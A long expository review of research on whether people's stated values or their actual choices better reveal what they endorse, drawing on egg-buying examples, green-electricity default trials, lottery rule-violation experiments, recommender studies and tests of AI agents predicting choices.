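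Armstrong and Mindermann largely accept that all learning from data needs some assumptions, and that very few are needed to rule out absurd explanations of a user's behavior. They hope that a small set of assumptions plus enough data will work. But an assistant also has to choose between plausible explanations. A user with a *W* of $1.20 who compares prices may place the same orders for months as a user with a *W* of $3 who never looks at the eggs, and ruling out absurd explanations doesn't help the assistant tell them apart.

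Evidence about how someone decides can help show what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, which could serve either of two opposite aims. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell from its code whether she used the cards or Bob's manner, provided we knew what the variables stood for.

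A shopping app's browsing records are a weak equivalent of that code. A user who opens the page for cage-free eggs, looks at the price and goes back to the $3 carton has probably compared the two, while one who taps "reorder" in two seconds probably hasn't. These records still need interpretation, because the first user might have opened the page by accident.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) take the more optimistic approach of building known human failings into the model. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

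Their model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward *t* days away by 1 + *kt*. With *k* at 1, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more than $100 in 30 days, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes their mind when the day comes. Only some of the simulated people foresee this and avoid temptation.

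The model inferred a character's preferences from its routes around a small grid of restaurants. It calculated how likely each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs and impatience was to produce those routes. In one test, the character ate at a donut store twice and once took a long detour to a vegetarian cafe. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the cafe, because the detour made sense as a way to avoid passing the donuts. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as a random error.

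Evans and colleagues then showed the same routes to 50 people, and 54% thought the character preferred the cafe. The paper's margin of error is 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. The comparison also measures only whether the model agrees with human observers, because a cartoon character has no real preference to check either against. Still, the experiment shows that a few ordinary assumptions can stop a program from concluding that a person's most frequent choice must be what they value most.

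The same approach weakens the evidence from twenty cartons of caged eggs. The user might have a *W* of $3 but reorder without looking in 95% of weeks, and switch as soon as they look. Such a user has a 36% chance of buying caged eggs twenty times in a row. Even compared with someone who was certain to buy caged eggs every time, the evidence against this possibility is less than three to one, instead of 500 million to one.

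The 95% figure is an assumption, and at 50% the evidence would again be overwhelming. The assistant could estimate the figure from other behavior, such as how often the user changes anything in a repeated order. So modest assumptions are often enough to narrow down a person's values, but the conclusion can depend heavily on a number that can't be estimated from the egg purchases.

### Impulse and reflection

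When a bias like impatience leads a person to make conflicting choices, it is unclear which ones reflect the person's values. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

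In their model, someone scrolls through posts or videos on an online platform, with an impulsive self and a reflective self sharing control. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self goes on to the next item with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective self wants more. Each item is worth *v* on average while the reflective self still wants more, and nothing after that. Every item also takes time that the person could have spent on something worth 1.

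The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Impulse then adds another *p*/(1 − *p*), so

- the average number of items is 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- the average benefit is (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* is 2, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0, the user watches five videos and gets a benefit of 5. If the platform then raises *p* to 0.8 by making its videos harder to stop watching but no better, the user watches nine videos and the benefit falls to 1. When *p* is about 0.83, the user watches ten and the benefit is zero. Above that, the reflective self, which decides whether to visit, stops visiting.

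So a platform that keeps raising *p* to increase viewing will do best, by its own measure, exactly when its users get no benefit. Yet more viewing can also be good for users. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.9, the user also watches ten videos but gets a benefit of 10. The platform sees the same average in both cases. It can misread users' behavior in this way even when it wants to make them happy, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume it does.

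Grocery orders can be ambiguous in a similar way. Customers place larger orders through Instacart's assistant, Clementine, but the extra items may be things they are glad to have found, or just snacks it showed them when they were easily tempted.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of data that could separate the two selves:

- Surveys after a visit can show whether people are happier with long sessions than with short ones. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably good but hard to stop consuming.
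- People can say how much time they meant to spend. In the example above, a user who wanted five videos and watched nine has an excess of four, which implies that *p* is 0.8.
- The number of people who visit at all is informative because the reflective self makes that decision. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign.
- A platform can add breaks. These should shorten sessions a lot if impulse is driving them, and have little effect otherwise.

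The first two rely on what people say, so they bring back the biases of stated preferences. The last two use behavior alone, but they have to assume which self controls each decision. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. That is a reasonable normative assumption for potato chips, but someone could also regret, on reflection, having been too strict with themselves.

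This model fits egg purchases poorly, since few people find a $3 carton hard to resist. But like the party guest, the egg buyer chooses from what someone else decides to offer.

### Preselected green electricity

Electricity is a good test of how much this matters, because green and ordinary power work equally well and customers can switch with a click or a phone call. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomized trial on a German supplier's website. According to Scientific American's *The Power of the Nudge to Change Our Energy Future*, customers signing up for a contract saw a button for fully renewable electricity, which would cost an average household about €10 more a year. The button was already on for a random half of the customers and off for the rest, and the price updated whenever they clicked it.

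Mundaca and Moncreiff (2021) report in *New Perspectives on Green Energy Defaults* that, among 41,952 households, 7.2% bought green power when they had to opt in and 69.1% when they had to opt out.

The supplier's site assigned households at random, so the two groups should have had almost the same values. But if *b* were 0.3 per euro, a noisy-choice model that ignored the button would estimate that a typical household valued green power at about €1.50 a year in one group and €12.70 in the other. A different *b* would change both figures but couldn't make them equal.

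It is better to consider the two groups together. About 7% wanted green power enough to select it, and 31% disliked the extra cost enough to remove it. If everyone who would select green power would also keep it when it was preselected, the other 62% would have accepted either tariff. We can infer very little from their contracts about how they value the environment, except that most of them probably don't feel strongly about €10.

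In the trial, Ebeling and Lotz also found that when households had to select green power, more did so in counties with more Green Party support. They found no such relationship when green power was preselected. A program that learned from households with the preselected option would therefore have missed even the weak evidence of people's politics in the other group's choices.

The researchers doubt that inattention explains the effect. When they posed the choice hypothetically to 290 Americans online, 84% of those who had green power preselected could later recall what they had chosen. Lotz suggested in Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* that people easily make excuses for not choosing green power but find it hard to actively reject a good cause. If so, many households chose deliberately under either default, and the preselected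 button changed what the choice meant to them. Lotz also warned that green power was extremely cheap in this trial, so the effect might not carry over to places where it costs more.

Researchers can try to find out what people really prefer by removing the default, but the experiments that Mundaca and Moncreiff review gave different results. In a 2008 study by Pichert and Katsikopoulos, 67% chose green power when there was no default, about the same as the 68% who kept it when it was the default. Only 41% chose it when the default was conventional power. In a 2014 study by Momsen and Stoerk, 48% chose green power when there was no default, and 70% kept it when it was the default.

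### Does staying mean agreeing?

Most customers moved to a green default stay on it, although people who were only going along with it for the moment might be expected to leave later. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) covers two Swiss suppliers that moved existing customers to a slightly more expensive renewable tariff unless they opted out. University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* gives the figures for the suppliers' households, about 234,000 in total. The share on conventional power fell from 97% to 15% at one supplier and from 98.8% to 11% at the other. At the first, 80% of households were still on the green tariff in the sixth year. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomized trial, but few other causes could move so many customers at once.

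Customers who keep a default for years without complaint may not approve of it. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, tested this in a Swiss city whose only electricity supplier had introduced a green default in 2013. Customers could choose among five contracts, from cheap and conventional to expensive and very green, with the default in the middle. Four years later, over 75% of households still had the default. The researchers then asked customers which of the five they would choose now if none were preselected.

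Of the 892 respondents on the default contract, 275 (31%) chose it again. Another 371 (42%) wanted a cheaper, less green contract, and 246 (28%) wanted a greener, more expensive one. Poorer households were more likely to be paying for more green power than they wanted. Half of those earning up to 6,000 Swiss francs a month preferred a cheaper contract, compared with about a third of those earning over 10,000.

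Some of this mismatch is noise. Even among respondents who had left the default and picked their own contract, 40% gave a survey answer that didn't match it, compared with 69% of those on the default. The survey choice was also hypothetical, although the researchers used a cheap-talk script to discourage exaggeration. Hypothetical bias could explain why people said they wanted greener power than they had, but it can't easily explain the larger group who said they wanted something cheaper, because that answer doesn't make them look generous.

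Ghesla and colleagues found that people who stayed with the default were more likely to report having put off the decision, found it complex or taken the default as a recommendation. Each reason implies a different planner, or way of turning values into choices, and only the last involves trusting the company's judgment.

An assistant also cannot correct for defaults by assuming they always shift choices by the same amount. Mundaca and Moncreiff ran an online experiment in which 518 people in the UK imagined moving to a new town and choosing an electricity tariff, with green power costing about £2.50 a month more. They found no effect of the default, although their sample was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized one. They suggest that defaults may work less well where people distrust energy companies or find green tariffs confusing. How closely a user checks the items an assistant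 adds may likewise depend on how much the user trusts it.

An assistant that always preselects the $3 carton never learns whether the egg buyer would switch to it if the $5 carton were preselected, or would keep the default, as most of the German households did.

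## Which signal better predicts the choice a person endorses on reflection?

In a 2022 experiment with gambles, people who wanted to follow a rule broke it about as often as people who didn't. But when the researchers showed those who wanted to follow the rule that they had broken it, they were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule. What people say can therefore be almost useless for predicting their next choice and still be a good guide to the choice they would endorse on reflection. Later experiments found this for some rules but not others, and none of these experiments involved an ethical purchase.

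### How researchers can measure endorsement

To find out what the egg buyer endorses, a researcher could show them on one screen that they said farmers should not keep hens in cages and that they have bought caged eggs for twenty weeks. The buyer could then revise the statement or change what they buy. Someone who switches to the $5 carton has treated the purchases as the mistake. Someone who replies that they were talking about the law, not their own shopping, has narrowed the statement and stands by the purchases. A buyer can also leave both as they are, perhaps because they can't afford better eggs this year or are tired of answering questions.

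The result depends on how the researcher sets up the question. If the answer doesn't affect the order, it is just another statement with no consequences for the buyer. If the wording on the screen reads as an accusation of inconsistency, the buyer may switch to escape the criticism. And if the buyer can change only the eggs, the researcher has decided in advance that the purchase is wrong rather than the stated value.

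Predicting a person's next purchase is different from predicting the choice they would endorse on reflection. Suppose the buyer reorders caged eggs in 95% of weeks but would switch for good after seeing the two facts together. A program that always predicts caged eggs would be right about the next purchase 95% of the time but wrong about the endorsed choice. Researchers who score AI agents on a person's next choice, as Ellis and Huang did, can't detect this error.

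### Rules people chose and then broke

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, on six rules that economists regard as part of rational choice. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires someone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A again when only A and B are available. A shopper would break it by choosing $5 eggs over $3 eggs only when the store also has a $7 carton.

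For each rule, people decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. At the end, the researchers picked one decision at random and paid it out, so any decision could affect a person's pay. If the person had selected the rule in that decision, the researchers applied it to lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Letting a rule choose is a lot like telling an assistant "always buy cage-free," so it is a stronger statement than an opinion about farming. People selected the rules about 85% of the time.

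Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, many of which earlier researchers had used to show that people break the rules. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, people saw each conflict on a screen. For example, someone might have chosen a 20% chance of $10 from three lotteries, but a 40% chance of $6 when one of the other lotteries was missing. They could change either lottery choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

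Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people the opposite of each rule, to see whether they would accept any rule they were shown. The opposite of the rule above requires someone who picks A from three options to pick B when only A and B are left. People selected these opposites only about 10% of the time. The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500 people and one rule, independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B must still prefer A when both come with the same chance of getting some third lottery instead.

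| People broke | Conflicts | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the six rules (lab) | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| The opposite of a rule (lab) | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| The opposite of independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the first row, people changed their choice to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 13%. In another 37%, they kept both the rule and the choice that broke it. These cases also matter to an assistant that has to fill a basket, because they bring the share of conflicts in which the original choice stood to half. If egg buyers behaved the same way, about half would switch to the $5 carton and half would keep buying the $3 one, although most of that second half would still say that cages are wrong. Their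 words would predict what they still believed better than their purchases would, but would be hardly better at predicting what they wanted in the basket.

Fatigue may explain some of the 37%. People left 31% of conflicts alone the first time they faced one for a given rule and 40% the last time, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they selected more rules and faced more conflicts. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. Treating every unchanged choice as endorsed could therefore include choices people left alone because they wanted to finish.

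### Why the rule and the display matter

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) checked whether the result holds for each rule separately. The original analysis gave more weight to people who broke more rules, and one rule accounted for 194 of the 468 conflicts. The new analysis corrected for this and compared each rule with its opposite. People were clearly more likely to change their choices to fit the rule than to fit its opposite in only two cases: independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

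Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people see breaking the other four rules as a mistake, but for at least one of these rules there are too few data to tell. The consistency rule requires people to choose the same way when the same pair of lotteries comes up again. People changed their choices to fit it in 79% of conflicts, which suggests that they saw breaking it as a mistake, but the lab data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite rule for comparison.

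The team also ran a new experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. On average, those who had selected the rule and broken it changed their choices to follow it in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect appeared again but was much smaller than in the original lab data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. Inattention may explain part of the drop, since 51% of the online participants selected the opposite rule, which makes little sense. As before, selecting the real rule did not predict following it. People broke it 18% of the time if they had selected it and 19% if they hadn't.

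Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, gave people better reasons to break the rules. One rule, dominance, requires people to choose a lottery if, compared with the alternative, it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Suppose two lotteries each offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and the second only 58%. Dominance requires choosing the first. But the same random number decides both prizes, and for one number in five the first lottery pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would regret missing the €30 has a reason to choose the second.

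The researchers showed these details to 237 people in Bonn, left out the opposite rules, and called each rule a "choice assistant." People could revise all their choices, whether or not they had broken a rule. Of the violations with a clear interpretation, about 70% were intentional, meaning the person rejected the rule at the end and still broke it. In the other 30%, the person accepted the rule and changed their choices to fit it.

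Many of these people never wanted the rule, so their words and actions didn't conflict. This makes the result less of a reversal of the 2022 finding than it appears. When Herweg and colleagues excluded them, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. The people who remained are the better comparison for the egg buyer, who has already stated a value.

The next table uses it to compare the two experiments. It gives the share of conflicts that people settled in favor of the rule, excluding those they didn't clearly settle.

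| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Transitivity | 93% | 57% |
| Consistency | 100% | 55% |
| Branch independence (changing a prize that two lotteries share shouldn't change the choice) | 100% | 38% |

The order is almost reversed between the two columns. Some of the percentages rest on few cases, and Herweg and colleagues define consistency a little differently, as treating two lotteries with the same odds alike. Still, an assistant couldn't assume that a rate from either column is how often people side with what they said, because the rate depends on the rule, how people see their options, and whether they see any reason to make an exception.

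### Do people revise to please the researcher?

People who see a rule they selected next to a choice that breaks it may guess that the researcher wants them to fix the choice. If they wanted only to please the researcher, they would also change their choices to fit the opposite rules. In the lab, participants did this in 20% of conflicts, compared with 47% for the real rules, so a wish to please doesn't fully explain the lab result.

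Online, people changed their choices to fit independence and its opposite equally often, 31% of the time. For that rule, at least, they may have been following whatever was on the screen. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average did either about equally often. Some people may have deferred to the rule, or the rule may have helped those who found the lotteries hard. One participant said the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all.

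*Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, a 2020 paper by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, tests for pressure in another way. The researchers asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and described the same investments in several ways. When a student chose differently under two descriptions, the researchers showed the student both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. They also showed pairs of choices that already agreed. Students who took part twice changed a choice to remove a conflict 46% of the time, but changed only 1.9% of the pairs that agreed.

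So students didn't change their answers just because someone asked them to think again, but they may have changed them because they were shown a conflict. The researchers regret writing "you chose Option 1 *but* in another question you chose Option 2," since "but" suggests an error, and they recommend "and." Students said they had chosen what the experimenters wanted in only 1% of their explanations for a change, though those who wanted to please might not admit it.

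For 46% of the changes, students said they had made a mistake at first. For another 38%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as endorsing consistency, because thinking helped students understand their preferences. But the second answer could also mean that the experiment gave students new preferences.

Some students returned two to four weeks later and repeated the experiment, usually with different sums of money. If reflection brings people closer to a stable preference, their reconsidered choices should match across the two sessions more often than their initial ones. They matched only slightly more often, 72% of the time compared with 68%. Benjamin and colleagues treat this as support for their method, but say they haven't validated the assumption that reconsidered choices are closer to what people really prefer. One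 test would be whether people's real investments later move toward their reconsidered choices.

### What people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested software that acts on people's ideals. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained one recommendation system on the "actual" answers and another on the "ideal" answers. Another 6,488 people each got an article chosen by one of the systems or at random. The system trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, while the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal.

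The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two systems would have picked different articles. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who got the "ideal" one. Everyone then had to read the recommended article. People enjoyed the "actual" articles more, but the "ideal" ones left them feeling better off (3.9 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale) and more satisfied with how they had spent their time. They also said they would pay about 19% more for the "ideal" service, although nobody had to pay.

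A system that learned only from clicks would have recommended the scandal. The study shows that asking people what they would ideally choose predicts what they later approve of better than asking what they want right now. But it doesn't show that stated preferences are a better signal than behavior, because both systems learned from what people said they wanted. Nobody saw the two recommendations side by side and chose between them, so the study also leaves out a step in measuring endorsement. And people may call finance tips worthwhile because that is the respectable answer.

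*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) proposes using people's behavior over a longer period to learn what they think they should do. This might work for news, if people tire of scandals and return to better reporting. It wouldn't help with the egg buyer, because a longer record of weekly reorders would only show more orders of caged eggs.

### Tests closer to ethical purchases

To test this directly for ethical purchases, researchers would recruit people whose receipts conflict with a value they have professed. They would show people the conflict, let them revise either the value or the purchase with real money at stake, and ask a few weeks later whether they still agreed with their decision. None of the experiments above did this, so any conclusion about eggs is an extrapolation from lotteries, pensions and news.

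Some studies have used parts of this design. In 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported a study of students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read and discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, and others did the same with one on charitable giving. The researchers obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied the ethics of meat and stayed at 52% in the other group. In the first group, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29% in the second.

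In this study, reflection moved students' real purchases slightly closer to an ethical ideal. But the students didn't see their purchase records alongside their stated opinions, and the class may have changed their values rather than helped them act on values they already had.

Pressure may be a bigger problem in ethics than in lotteries, because few people are embarrassed about breaking the independence rule. In a door-to-door fundraising experiment that Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier published in 2012, some households got a flyer saying when the fundraiser would visit. The flyer reduced the share who opened the door by 9% to 25%. When it had a "do not disturb" box to tick, donations fell by 28% to 42%. Some people who would have given if asked evidently preferred not to be asked.

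A donation at the door is a real choice to spend money, but some donors would have avoided being asked if they could. Similarly, an egg buyer who agrees to the $5 carton when an assistant brings up their remark about hens may have preferred not to be asked. To check, the assistant could let the buyer turn off such questions and see whether they keep buying the better eggs.

### Discarding choices made in poor conditions

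Economists have also tried to decide which choices should count without asking people to revise them. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule that discards choices made under impaired conditions, such as when the person misunderstood the options, and compares the rest. If the person never chose *y* when *x* was available, the rule treats *x* as better for them than *y*. If they sometimes chose each, it doesn't rank the two options.

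Suppose the egg buyer bought caged eggs for seventeen weeks because of the meadow on the carton, then learned that the hens were caged. Over the next three weeks, at the same prices, they bought cage-free eggs twice and caged eggs once. The rule discards the first seventeen purchases and gives no ranking, because the other three conflict. If all three had been cage-free, the rule would have ranked cage-free eggs higher despite the seventeen earlier purchases. The remark about hens doesn't count, since the rule uses only choices.

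The difficult part is deciding what to discard. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, define the best choice as the option *x*, from the available set *X*, that maximizes

*u*(*F*(*x*)),

where *F*(*x*) describes the likely consequences of *x* and *u* measures how well they serve the person's aims. The egg buyer could fall short of this in several ways:

- They don't know what is in *X*, because the app lists the cage-free eggs three screens down.
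- They are wrong about *F*, because they think the hens in the picture laid the eggs.
- They know both but fail to pick the option that best serves their aims, perhaps because comparing every carton is too much work.
- They pursue the wrong aims. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove this.

A choice is "improvable" if someone with the same information and aims, but perfect at finding the best option, would choose differently. An improvable choice isn't always a mistake. A busy person may be right to reorder eggs without looking at other cartons, since comparing them takes time. But an assistant can compare them with almost no effort, so it might find a better option even when the user was right not to look for one.

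Testing whether people understand their options is the most common way to find improvable choices. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Bernheim and colleagues found that it missed a substantial fraction of the choices they knew to be improvable. They also asked people how confident they were, but low confidence often didn't mean that people thought they had chosen badly. Some were unsure how a gamble would turn out, and others barely preferred one option to the other. An assistant that asked users how sure they were about a choice would therefore have trouble interpreting low confidence.

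### Is there a consistent chooser underneath?

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected to correcting people's choices to find their true preferences. They argued that this assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, whose wishes are distorted by psychological errors. But psychologists haven't found such an agent, and good reasoning needn't produce consistent preferences. Someone with perfect information, attention and self-control could still want cake more when it is at the front of a cafeteria display. Since that involves no mistake in reasoning, correcting mistakes won't reveal whether the person "really" wants cake or fruit.

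If this is right, the egg buyer may have no fixed *W* for reflection to uncover. They might endorse the $5 carton after reading about hens and the $3 carton after reading their bank statement, while thinking clearly both times. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can handle this case because it can leave the two cartons unranked, an option an assistant loses if it treats one reflective answer as the buyer's true preference.

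The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can talk about such preferences without believing in an inner agent. According to Benjamin and colleagues, Hausman regards them as an account of "what matters most to this flesh-and-blood individual," which the individual can accept or dispute. This is a good defense of asking people to revise their choices, since the person makes the final decision, but it gives less support to an assistant that guesses what the user would say without asking.

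The experiments partly support both sides. The Cornell students' reconsidered choices matched across sessions 72% of the time, much less than we would expect if everyone had a consistent set of preferences that reflection could uncover. But the students removed most of their conflicts, and by the end of the second session a third of them had none left. People can apparently reach a consistent set of choices, but which set may depend partly on the day.

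### When words, actions or neither predict endorsement

For groceries, the following conditions are conjectures, because the evidence comes mainly from other kinds of choice.

A person's stated rule for choosing is likely to be a better guide than a purchase that breaks it when the rule is simple and the purchase looks like a mistake. People in the 2022 lab experiment changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with the rule of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and dropped the rule in only 2%. An egg buyer who told the assistant "only cage-free" and then picked the carton with a picture of a meadow would probably want to switch cartons. The buyer's remark about farmers is weaker evidence, because they can keep believing it whichever eggs they buy.

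Purchases are probably the better guide when the person knew the facts, compared the prices, and had a reason their statement left out. When the Cornell students kept conflicting choices, their most common explanation (57%) was that the two situations were different enough to justify it. Benjamin and colleagues also describe a 2016 study in which Zhang and Abaluck showed people on Medicare, the US health program for older people, how to find the cheapest insurance plan. Few wanted to switch. Some were satisfied with their plan and worried that a new one might be worse in a way they hadn't foreseen. Similarly, an egg buyer who has looked at the cage-free carton several times and gone back to the $3 one has probably already made the decision a researcher would ask them to make.

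Neither signal is much use when the person has never weighed the options against each other. Someone who criticizes cages while chatting about recipes and taps "reorder" every week hasn't weighed the hens' welfare against $2 either time. The signals are also weak when the person hardly cares which option they get. The Cornell students gave this explanation for 25% of the conflicts they kept. In these cases, the assistant can learn what the user endorses only by asking, and it may have to ask more than once. The students who returned after a few weeks had fewer conflicts than at the start of the first session but more than at its end, so some of what they had settled didn't last.

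## How well do AI systems learn a person's values from words and from choices?

An AI agent that knew 13 of a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their next ones, while an agent given the same person's written instructions predicted 71%. In another study, which measured how often software agreed with human judges about what a person valued, written reasons were a much better guide than choices. Both results can be true because predicting a person's next choice is a different task from matching a judge's opinion of their values. Neither study showed people where their words and choices conflicted and asked which choice they endorsed.

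### Past choices or written instructions?

Ellis and Huang ran the first study online with 267 American adults. Each person chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote. They also decided whether they would rather give the agent their choices or their instructions. Then they made 13 new choices. People earned $12 on average, and some of that could come from a lottery an agent had picked, so they had a reason to write useful instructions.

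The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. With no information about a person, the model correctly predicted 65% of the new choices, presumably because some lotteries appeal to almost everyone. So the instructions added 6 percentage points and the choices added 9, a difference of less than half a question out of 13.

The agent needed only two of the 13 choices to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions, or from questions designed to reveal common departures from standard economic theory. Two choices from the easy questions raised the prediction rate only to 68%.

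The instructions seem to have done worse because of how people wrote them. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent given only that description correctly predicted 73% of the new choices, statistically indistinguishable from the 74% predicted using the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own instructions averaged 239. So a text can contain about as much useful information as the choices, but most people left some of it out. The writer's skill also matters, since descriptions by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did no better than people's own instructions.

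Results varied widely between people. Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Choices had a bigger advantage among people who often switched between gambles that standard theory treats as equivalent. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words.

People couldn't reliably tell which method worked better for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% had picked that agent, which is not significantly different from guessing. An assistant that asked the egg buyer "Should I go by what you tell me or by what you buy?" would learn which method the buyer prefers, but perhaps not which one predicts better.

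### When an agent has both

The two agents made different predictions for about a quarter of the questions. When Claude had both the choices and the instructions, it followed the instructions in 67% of those conflicts, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4 in its own conflicts. Ellis and Huang think training may explain the difference, because Anthropic's methods put more explicit weight on a user's stated goals, but they didn't test this.

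Each question had only two answers, so in every conflict exactly one of the agents was right. Given the 3-point difference in overall accuracy, the choices must have been right in about 56% of Claude's conflicts and the instructions in 44%. Claude leaned toward the instructions, which were slightly worse at predicting the next choice. This tendency makes forecasts less accurate, but it may be useful in an assistant because users who give an instruction normally expect the assistant to follow it.

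If the models behaved the same way with groceries, the eggs a user gets could depend on which assistant they use. But the lottery experiment can't show which model would choose the right eggs, because it scored predictions against the person's next choice, not the choice they would endorse.

The instructions also differed from an ethical commitment. Someone who writes "take the highest average payment" is describing how they like to gamble, with their recent choices on the screen to remind them. They have no ideal to live up to and little reason to make themselves look better than they are. The egg buyer's remark about cages, by contrast, didn't describe their shopping. Ellis and Huang leave cases involving social desirability or impatience to future research because the person's true preferences may be unclear in those cases.

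### Letting reasons override choices

A study of Dutch energy policy comes closer to ethics. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) tried to infer how each person ranked five values from the way they divided 100 points among six policies and the reasons they gave. The municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân had collected these answers in spring 2020, when it asked residents what mattered to them in future energy decisions. Of the 1,376 people who took part, 876 explained at least one of their choices, giving 3,229 written reasons.

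To turn points into value scores, they used a value-option matrix, a table with a 1 wherever a value is relevant to a policy and a 0 elsewhere. A value counted as relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the written reasons for that policy mentioned it. Everyone started with the same matrix. The software then scored each value by adding up the points a person gave to the policies marked 1 for that value.

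The table shows the paper's example of someone who gave the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| Value | Municipality leads (10) | Residents do it themselves (20) | Market decides (30) | A few large sites (20) | Energy storage (0) | Become a major supplier (20) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
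| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

From the points alone, this person seems to care most about cost-effectiveness and then cooperation. But the person's own reasons may conflict with the matrix. In an example from Liscio and colleagues, someone supports energy storage and mentions cooperation as the reason, but the matrix links storage to cost-effectiveness, not cooperation. If cost-effectiveness ranks above cooperation for this person, the method changes the cost-effectiveness entry for storage from 1 to 0, for this person only.

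The person in the table gave storage no points, so that change wouldn't affect their scores. But if they had explained their 30 points for the market by mentioning only cooperation, the software would change the market's cost-effectiveness entry to 0. The score for cost-effectiveness would then fall from 100 to 70, and cooperation would come first with 80.

The method only subtracts points. In the storage example, cooperation gains no points for being the reason the person gave, so it can rise in the ranking only if the values above it lose points.

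The researchers' best method combined this rule with two others. One compares a person's reasons for different policies, and the other uses the reasons to break ties. The researchers tested the method by having two people familiar with the consultation read participants' choices and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each participant. When the two agreed, the combined method matched their judgments 2.64 times as well as the method that used choices alone.

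That ratio probably overstates how much better reasons are than choices as evidence of a person's values. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 in every column, so it always gets the maximum score of 100. The choices-only method therefore ranked it first, or tied for first, for every participant. A better method of inferring values from choices might have narrowed the gap.

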